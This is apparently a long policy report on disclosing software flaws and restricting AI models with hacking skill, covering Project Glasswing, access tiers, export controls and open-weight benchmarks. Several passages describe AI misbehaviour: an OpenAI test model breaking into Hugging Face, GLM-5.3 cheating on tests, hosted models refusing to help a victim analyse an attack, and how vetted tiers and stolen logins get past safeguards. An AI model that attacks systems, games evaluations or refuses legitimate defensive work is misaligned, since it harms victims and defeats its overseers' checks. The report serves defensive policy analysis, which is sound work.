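We can use these averages to see whom each policy exposes. Suppose that a software maker takes 60 days to patch a public flaw and 81 days (35% longer) to patch one reported privately. Under full disclosure, new attackers begin to attack on day 40. Under coordinated disclosure, they learn about the flaw from the patch on day 81 and begin to attack 16 days later, on day 97. One organisation installs patches within 7 days and another takes 60 days.

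| | Days exposed under full disclosure | Days exposed under coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Quick organisation, to new attackers | 27 | 0 |
| Slow organisation, to new attackers | 80 | 44 |
| Quick organisation, to attackers who already knew | 67 | 88 |
| Slow organisation, to attackers who already knew | 120 | 141 |

Coordinated disclosure protects both organisations better from people who learn about the flaw through publication, while full disclosure protects them better from people who had already found it, because the patch comes out three weeks sooner. Full disclosure would be better still for an organisation that could switch off the faulty feature on the first day, but that requires someone who reads security announcements and knows what to switch off.

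The choice therefore depends partly on how much harm attackers do before anyone publishes the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such early attacks in data the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million real computers. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether anyone had downloaded them before the flaws became public.

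They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to early attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case two and a half years. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That increase is a weaker argument for secrecy than it seems, because nobody could patch these flaws during the 312 days, and antivirus programs could not recognise the attacks by their usual signatures. The increase is also a maximum, based on counts of malicious file variants, some of which may be repackaged copies. The method missed about eight known cases a year, including some highly targeted attacks, so early attacks are probably more common than the study suggests.

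Disclosing a software flaw changes who is likely to be harmed. A secret way into popular software could sell for up to $500,000, and a buyer who pays that much will probably save it for valuable targets, such as a company's designs or a dissident's messages. Once the flaw is public, anybody can attack people who haven't installed the patch. Secrecy may therefore be better for a small charity that patches late but worse for a dissident whose phone a government is already reading.

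Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared the two kinds of disclosure using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. They report in LSE Business Review that attacks started sooner under full disclosure but also ended sooner, and that the total number was about the same. They infer that firms put protections in place earlier, so attackers gave up earlier. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that there were slightly fewer attacks in total under full disclosure, but that they reached slightly more of the firms.

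All 960 firms were clients of a company that monitored their security. An organisation that can't afford such a service would face the earlier attacks without necessarily getting the earlier protection. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that weaker and poorer groups may bear more of the harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, the journal article on the study, adds that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. If AI models keep finding flaws faster than people can deal with them, defenders may be overworked all the time.

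### How quickly attacks come now

These studies use data that are more than a decade old, and attackers have become faster since. Several security companies track this speed, but each measures a different interval. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts from the publication of a CVE entry to the first known exploitation. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts from publication until the flaw appears on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) compares the start of exploitation with the release of the patch, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures in that series.

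| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time from publication to the US government's list (Rapid7) | 8.5 days in 2024 | 5 days in 2025 |
| Average time from patch to exploitation (Help Net Security) | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |

The negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Patching can still protect users. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and another 46 days after, the average is −7 days, but anyone who installs the second patch within a month is safe from that attack.

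These figures all leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the vast majority. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026. So far, attackers don't seem to favour the flaws that AI finds, though they have had little time to use the newest ones.

The trend is mixed. Garrity (2026) reported in *State of Exploitation 2026* that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, even as the number of published flaws grew.

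However, defenders are not keeping up. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) says that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, while the number of these flaws needing urgent attention is growing rapidly.

### Organisations that patch late

Trailing-edge organisations, which spend little on security, are common. A 2025 UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

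Most of these businesses have got away with it because nobody bothered to attack them. Until recently an attack needed skilled people at many stages, and there were far more weak targets than skilled criminals. Suppose that breaking into a small charity takes $5,000 of an expert's time, has a one-in-ten chance of success and would bring in $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, which is less than the attack costs, so a sensible criminal wouldn't attempt it. If an AI model can do the work for $100, the same attack becomes profitable, even though nothing about the charity has changed.

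Murphy and Stone also expect AI to remove other barriers. People with little technical knowledge will be able to launch attacks, and AI models can search the internet for computers still running a faulty version. Police may also find attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on a group's habits and favourite tools. VulnCheck's steady count of early exploitation doesn't settle whether this August 2025 prediction was right, because it counts flaws, and criminals could use the same 200 flaws against many more organisations.

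Defenders can use AI too. Google and Meta have used it to write patches, and it can check new code before release. It can also keep a list of every program an organisation runs, which might have found the web application that Equifax forgot. Murphy and Stone accept this, and expect defenders to eventually have the advantage in spotting intruders inside their own networks. But they point out that writing patches rarely causes the delay. Of the flaws that Project Zero reports, software makers already fix about 97% before its deadline, including any extension.

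In the earlier example, suppose AI lets attackers strike one day after a patch comes out instead of 16. Under coordinated disclosure, the quick organisation is now exposed to new attackers for 6 days instead of none, and the slow one for 59 days instead of 44. If AI also halves the time the maker needs to write the patch, both organisations gain about 40 days of protection against attackers who already knew about the flaw. But their exposure to new attackers stays the same, because those attackers start work only when the patch appears. To reduce that exposure, the organisations have to install patches faster.

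Publishing a flaw therefore protects people who get the repair before they are attacked. People whose phones update themselves overnight often do, so they clearly benefit from the pressure that publication puts on the maker. A business in the 68% without a two-week policy often won't get the repair in time, and publication may do it more harm than good unless attackers were already using the flaw against it.

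This is more a reason to install patches faster than to keep flaws secret. Software that runs on its maker's computers gets patches without the customer doing anything, and Murphy and Stone note that such services are consistently repaired faster. They also want governments to subsidise security help for small organisations, and to let people sue a company that loses their data through negligence. The threat of a lawsuit would give a company like Equifax a reason to protect the 148 million people who depended on it, though it would do little for a charity with no money to spend on security.

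Some users will never get a fix for a published flaw. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free encryption software built into a wide range of products. Web servers were easy to update, but owners of industrial control systems and other devices had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its software, and some manufacturers had gone out of business. Owners of devices from those manufacturers could still benefit from publication, but only by learning that they needed to disconnect or replace the devices.

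## Who is protected when a powerful AI model goes only to selected users?

Coordinated disclosure gives a software maker a head start on fixing one flaw. A company whose AI model can find thousands of flaws can give a much bigger head start by letting selected defenders use the model first. Few of those defenders will be rural hospitals or small charities. Most vulnerable organisations depend on early access going to the people who make or maintain their software.

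### Who should get the head start

Differential access is a strategy of giving defenders better access to a model's hacking abilities than attackers get. The developer decides how much to restrict access based on how capable the model is. If the model is fairly weak, the developer can let everyone use it, or even publish the weights, and help important defenders adopt it. If the model is stronger, the developer checks who the users are and lets some of them do more than others. If the model would give a poorly funded gang the abilities of a state, the developer takes the strictest option and gives access only to a few defenders.

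The UK's AI Security Institute rates hacking skill on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A cautious developer goes by a model's best result, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another counts as a 5. Skill is easier to measure than harm, but it is only a rough guide to harm, partly because a skill rating doesn't account for what attackers can already get elsewhere.

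Which organisations get access depends on how many people rely on them, whether they can use the model well, and whether they can keep it secure, because anyone who steals their login can use the model too.

| | Able to use the model well and keep it safe | Not yet able to |
|---|---|---|
| Many people rely on it | A maker of operating systems or a large cloud company: gets access first | A power company or water utility: high priority, but needs help |
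| Few people rely on it directly | An independent security researcher: gets access later, and loses it early if the model becomes more dangerous | A small business: usually left out |

A rural hospital tends to fall in the bottom right of this table because it serves a small town and has poor security. Ranking defenders this way can therefore widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Supporters of differential access acknowledge this and propose helping the weaker ones indirectly. A security company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks could use the model on behalf of them all. The developer or a government could also keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks on other organisations at their request. The hospital would then get a list of its weaknesses without needing access to the model.

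That list might have little to do with flaws in software. In 2021 attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote login without multi-factor authentication. Attacks on a petrochemical plant in 2017 and on Israeli water systems in 2020 also relied on badly configured equipment and exploited no major software flaw. A model that reads code would have helped little in any of these cases. A person checking the settings would have helped more, and might not need an advanced model to do it.

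### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried the strictest version of this strategy in 2026. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The project had about 50 partners at first. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

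Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a lot of the internet's traffic, found 400 of these in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

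Firefox is the best example in favour of selective access, because its users got the repairs through browser updates without needing access to Mythos themselves. Other benefits stayed with the partners. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. A small bank outside the programme could face the same fraud without that help.

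Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water and healthcare were poorly represented among the first partners. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from these industries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing 200 organisations this way is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people. A county hospital would never meet that threshold, though the maker of its software might. Anthropic also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools eventually, so the programme reached a tiny share of them.

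How much the selected users gained is disputed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. If that is right, the restriction may have hurt excluded defenders less than it seems, because defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, not exploit them as attackers must. Working exploits still help defenders by proving that a flaw is serious.

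The head start may also have been short. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) write in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable capabilities. GPT-5.5 was a hosted model with safeguards, but an attacker who could get around them had much less reason to steal Mythos.

### Found, reported and patched

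Glasswing's partners repair their own software, and outsiders see little of that work. Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software that other people maintain, and it publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
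|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reports with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, but the number still waiting for one tripled. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to most maintainers being early in the 90 days they normally get before publication. By November, those 90 days had passed for all flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, fewer than 40% of the reports made by that date had led to a known patch.

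Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they released about three known patches a day. Even if the reports stopped, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at that rate.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those will be wrong. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it and decide that others are not worth fixing. But a flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, even if users haven't installed it.

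Six outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real. The slow work now came after a flaw was found, and every stage of it needed people. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Organisations that owned the code patched flaws faster. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't need Mythos, and they didn't have to persuade a stranger to accept a report. This suggests that who did the repairs mattered more than who had the best model, although these flaws may have been easier to find and fix.

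VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the harshest account of the project. VulnCheck sells companies a service for prioritising which flaws to fix. On 2 November, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. It also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 19 of 34 reports not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Those reports came from OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to projects that ask for them and leaves much of the checking to the maintainers. A project run by a single volunteer may not have time for this, even if a large one does.

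KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply, accepts some of this criticism but argues that some of it misreads the figures. It points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products, and that none of this appears in Anthropic's ledger. This is a fair point, but the partners' own figures are too incomplete to settle the matter. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports a survey in which some partners said they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but fewer than half of them said how many they had patched.

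In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (June 2026) called it a big problem that Anthropic would not release details and was asking people to trust it. Some secrecy is necessary, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But a partner could publish how many flaws it had patched, and how quickly, without revealing where they were.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be true, but the number would also be low if defenders' head start had worked, because attackers cannot easily use flaws that nobody has told them about.

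The unpatched flaws will become more dangerous once others can find them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, a period that began in December 2026. Commey's measure of a defender-first window counts only protection in place before adversaries catch up. By that measure, thousands of these reports have not yet protected anyone.

### Paying for the repairs

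On 8 October Anthropic itself said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that sends engineers as well as models to organisations that run power grids, water systems and transport networks. This looks more useful to a small water utility than access to a model alone, because an engineer on site can notice that a control system is open to the internet and help the utility's only technician fix it.

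Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. The grants are credits for using Claude, which can pay for a model to write a patch. But much of the delay comes from reviewing patches, and credits can't pay a volunteer to take a week off work to do that.

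Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse announced on 14 July 2026, is meant to route reports of flaws found by AI to defenders who can act on them. This could help when several companies' models find the same flaw and one maintainer would otherwise receive a separate report from each. But a clearinghouse can pass on thousands of reports without making anyone safer, so it should be judged by how many flaws get repaired and how many users install the repairs.

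Anthropic also plans to shorten its disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline hurries maintainers, but it also gives organisations that patch late less time. Anthropic says it has already fixed more than 18,000 security issues of its own. A company with the best model and plenty of engineers can cope with a 30-day deadline much more easily than a charity can.

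### Applying for access

By October, selective access had become something that people could apply for. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and that qualifying professionals can have some of the blocks removed. The programme absorbed Glasswing, and has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
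|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing programs that exploit flaws | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and aircraft controls | None, since the US government helps review each applicant |

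This is much more open than Glasswing was in April. Regional hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can apply too, with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. The ordinary models still help anyone review code or patch known flaws.

Some of the most vulnerable organisations will still fail to qualify. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires an organisation applying for Defense Access to confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication, which most rural hospitals in the United States do not use. From 15 December 2026, the authentication must also resist phishing (attempts to trick users into giving away their login details). The rule is reasonable because a criminal could easily break into a hospital with weak logins and use the model, but it makes the places with the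 worst security the least likely to get access.

Organizations without access to Claude can get help through a security firm, which can apply to use the model on its customers' behalf. The customers receive the finished work without using the model themselves. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. A hospital, for example, would not have to pass the security test, but it would have to find and pay a firm.

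The access tiers appear to block what they are supposed to block. In a test of multi-stage attacks that Todd describes, safeguards stopped the generally available model at the first request every time. They blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of the 50, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that level, protection therefore depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring the users. A criminal who joined an approved testing firm, or stole an employee's login, would get nearly everything that the restriction was meant to deny.

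OpenAI also restricted access to Cyber after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to the headline of a TechCrunch story of 30 April linked in AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. The newsletter also lists an OpenAI post of 14 April on "trusted access" for cyber defence. Two such programmes are better for defenders than one, since a researcher turned away by one company can try the other. But if both companies ask for the same proof, a researcher who can't provide it will be turned away by both.

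### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, commercial hosted models refused to help. The company finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Accounts differ on whether it named the providers whose models had refused.

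Records of an attack contain the attacker's commands, so a safeguard that looks for such commands may refuse requests from victims as well as attackers. A provider can exempt people it has vetted, and Anthropic's Defense Access now covers the investigation of attacks. But two days is a long time to wait while an intruder may still be inside. To avoid that wait, an organisation would need to apply before it was attacked, and small organisations rarely plan that far ahead.

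The open model helped Hugging Face after safeguards had shut it out, because it had experts and computers powerful enough to run a large model. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send records of the break-in to another company. A hospital in the same position would probably have had neither the experts nor the computers, but it could still benefit from the open model by hiring someone equally capable.

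The case also poses a problem for supporters of restriction, because the intruder was a model still being tested. Keeping a model from the public does not protect anyone from the company testing it.

### When a government closes the gate

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The company said the order directed it to suspend all access to both models. They returned on 1 July.

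Export controls normally limit what foreigners can get, but this order cut off Americans as well. Foreign users still had less recourse. An American company can go to court or complain to a member of Congress, but a hospital in Kenya that used the model to check its software would have had to wait for the US government to reverse the order. Later that summer, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

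Losing a model for nineteen days is a nuisance to most people, but it could be a serious problem for a security firm that uses it to protect 300 hospitals, because all 300 would lose that help on the same day. Attackers would lose less if they used a mixture of stolen, foreign and open models. Commey lists political capture and the failure of a shared service among the possible harms of control, but sets these harms at zero in the baseline calculation. After June 2026 that assumption looks too favourable to controlled access, at least for defenders who depend on a single provider. These defenders should keep a second model ready, preferably one that nobody can switch off.

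An earlier attempt to control hacking tools also hindered defenders. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to their list. Happe and colleagues describe how the rules interfered with ordinary security work, such as telling someone in another country about a flaw or paying foreign researchers for finding one. After researchers and large companies protested, the United States declined to apply the rules as first written, and their scope was narrowed. The drafters were trying to stop the sale of spying tools, not to hinder people who repair software. A gatekeeper's good intentions are therefore not enough, and it helps if the people affected can object and get the rules changed.

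Ordinary commercial and diplomatic interests can also lead to exclusion. In Anthropic's top tier, the US government helps review applicants who want to test systems such as power grids. A country on bad terms with Washington might be refused, or might not want to describe its grid's weaknesses to American officials. The people who depend on that grid are just as vulnerable, whatever their government's foreign policy.

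Commey's model includes a simple account of a company's own incentives. The company cares about its profit minus some fraction of the harm that its policy causes:

Company's payoff = π − χ*J*

π is profit, *J* is the total harm, and χ (chi) is the share of the harm that falls on the company through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. Suppose χ is 0.1, and one policy earns the company $2 million more than another but does $15 million more harm. The company's share of that harm is $1.5 million, so it comes out half a million ahead by choosing the worse policy. The harm could come from letting in a careless customer who pays well, or from leaving out a utility that pays nothing. Making χ larger, for example through legal liability, would bring the company's interests closer to everyone else's.

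### Monitoring and withdrawal

The argument for restricting access is that the provider can monitor how a model is used and intervene. Anthropic requires people in its verification programme to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so that it can look for misuse. It can limit or withdraw their access if it detects a breach of its rules. If an approved testing firm starts attacking hospitals, the company may notice and can cut the firm off within minutes, but nobody can cut off a gang running a downloaded model.

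The June order shows how powerful the ability to withdraw a model is. A company took a model away from everyone within days of launching it for general use. If criminals had just discovered a way around its safeguards, that might have prevented a great deal of harm. But being able to cut off everyone this quickly is also dangerous, and people at risk need some assurance about how that power will be used.

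Applicants who are refused access have little recourse at present. Those whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but only to the same company. An independent appeal would help, especially for defenders who cannot afford a lawyer. Regularly publishing how many applicants were refused, by country and size of organisation, would also help. These figures would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and they would show whether small hospitals and foreign utilities were getting access or were only entitled to apply.

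Monitoring also creates risks for defenders. The records of a security test list an organisation's weaknesses, so a provider that keeps them for thousands of customers becomes an attractive target. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control. That should reassure a large bank, but few small charities will have such a system.

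## What have freely downloadable AI models done for attackers and defenders?

Restricting a hosted model keeps its abilities from attackers only until somebody releases an open-weight model that is about as good. In 2026 the British and American governments both measured that delay for hacking abilities.

### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in code. Eighteen tasks were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the eight hardest would normally need an expert with at least ten years in the field. The models had five attempts at each task.

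AISI also tested whether a model could carry out a long attack from start to finish. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exercise is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to part of the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalized for mistakes that would set off alarms in a real company.

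The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and got as far on the simulated network as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5 came out, but did much worse on the network. AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

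The four-month figure is more reliable because AISI had far more short tasks than networks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also supports it. The assessment used different tests and likewise found that the model's hacking skill was similar to Opus 4.6's.

A few months can still make a big difference when models improve quickly. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump.

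*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that models distilled from American ones no longer consistently fall short of the originals, and gives the security skills of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM 5.1, as an example. It was responding to an April 2026 White House memorandum, which said that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

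Open models improved quickly that summer. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights within two weeks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of an attack called "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

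The two institutes took this as a sign that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself, if someone told it to and gave it a way into their systems. Many rural hospitals are small and weakly defended. However, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit, which gives an attacker control of the target, on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. The best models achieved it on about 20.

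### What an attack costs

AISI also estimated what each model cost to run. A long run on a simulated network used up to 100 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The cost estimates for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in the comparison solved every time.

| Models compared | Kind of test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | One long run | About $85 | $46 |
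| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | One long run | About $85 | $1.19 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | One short task | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | One short task | $12.50 | $0.28 |

In the long runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 attack was much less successful than Opus 4.5's $85 attack, although a criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

These figures are based on the prices that the developers advertise for their own hosted services. AISI ran the open models elsewhere, and says that real computing costs may differ. Someone who pays Z.ai $46 for a run is also using Z.ai's computers, where Z.ai can see the requests. To keep the requests private, an attacker has to rent or buy powerful machines and run the model on them, which costs more unless the attacker uses them a lot.

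The difference between $46 and $85 hardly matters for a single attack. Price matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of small organisations, since a thousand runs would cost $85,000 with Opus 4.5 and about $1,200 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices also help volunteers, because a maintainer with no budget might pay 28 cents to check something but not $12.50.

### GLM-5.3, from announcement to download

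On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. Until then only selected security partners would have access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was the first time, as far as they knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the researcher said Chinese companies were becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open models.

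Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. The company had not intended this, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer trying to build a defensive tool may therefore end up with an offensive one, and learn this only when it tests the finished model.

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also published a *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger") listing 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Of these, 107 were critical and 990 were high in severity. The oldest dated from 1981, and Z.ai calculated that the average flaw had existed for 26.6 years before its models found it. Few attackers are likely to have known about flaws that had gone unnoticed for so long, so a model that can find them gives attackers new flaws to exploit.

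The weights were public by mid-September. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Were the flaws repaired before the release?

The ledger did not record how many of the flaws had been fixed. By 14 August, Z.ai had published details of 53 of them, about 2%, and was keeping 2,383 secret. People usually publish a flaw once a fix exists, so most of the 53 had probably been fixed, and maintainers may have quietly fixed some of the others.

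Two weeks was too short to repair many more flaws. Maintainers were releasing about three known patches a day for the flaws that Anthropic reported, and at that rate they would have fixed about 45 of Z.ai's in two weeks. Under Commey's formula for a defender-first window, using his baseline figures, a two-week window succeeds about 9% of the time, compared with 42% for three months.

Once Z.ai released the weights, anybody with suitable computers could use the same model to search the same 269 projects for flaws. An attacker could expect to find some of the flaws on the list, though not all, and would need only one that a hospital had not patched. Z.ai could have waited until maintainers had fixed, say, the 107 critical flaws. Waiting would have delayed the model's benefits for other defenders, but those were the flaws that the release made most dangerous.

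Like Z.ai's partners, Anthropic's partners had a head start. They had been using Mythos Preview since April, and some of them maintain software that Z.ai scanned, such as the Linux kernel, so the two companies may well have found some of the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among the findings in Anthropic's ledger in November, so the number of distinct flaws is probably smaller than the two ledgers' combined total.

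### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

Z.ai's announcement highlighted a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5's. The score is weaker evidence of an ability to find new flaws than it seems. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the research paper behind CyberGym reported 759 crashes, which people then checked by hand and narrowed to nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. A volunteer who received all 759 reports would have to review about 84 for each new flaw.

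ExploitBench is a better guide to what attackers gain. The figures below come from different testers, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | April | 57% | CAISI |
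| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | June | 78% | Z.ai |

If Z.ai's figure is about right, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview at this task within about four months. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), so Z.ai is not the only source for the improvement.

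GLM-5.3 is further behind on long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model attempted 13 attacks based on real incidents. It completed three at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

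Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which gave it a clue or supported what it had already found. It will have no such memory of a program that a hospital wrote for its own use, so tests on famous open-source projects may overstate how much GLM-5.3 helps attackers and defenders with private software.

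### Anthropic's warning and the case for release

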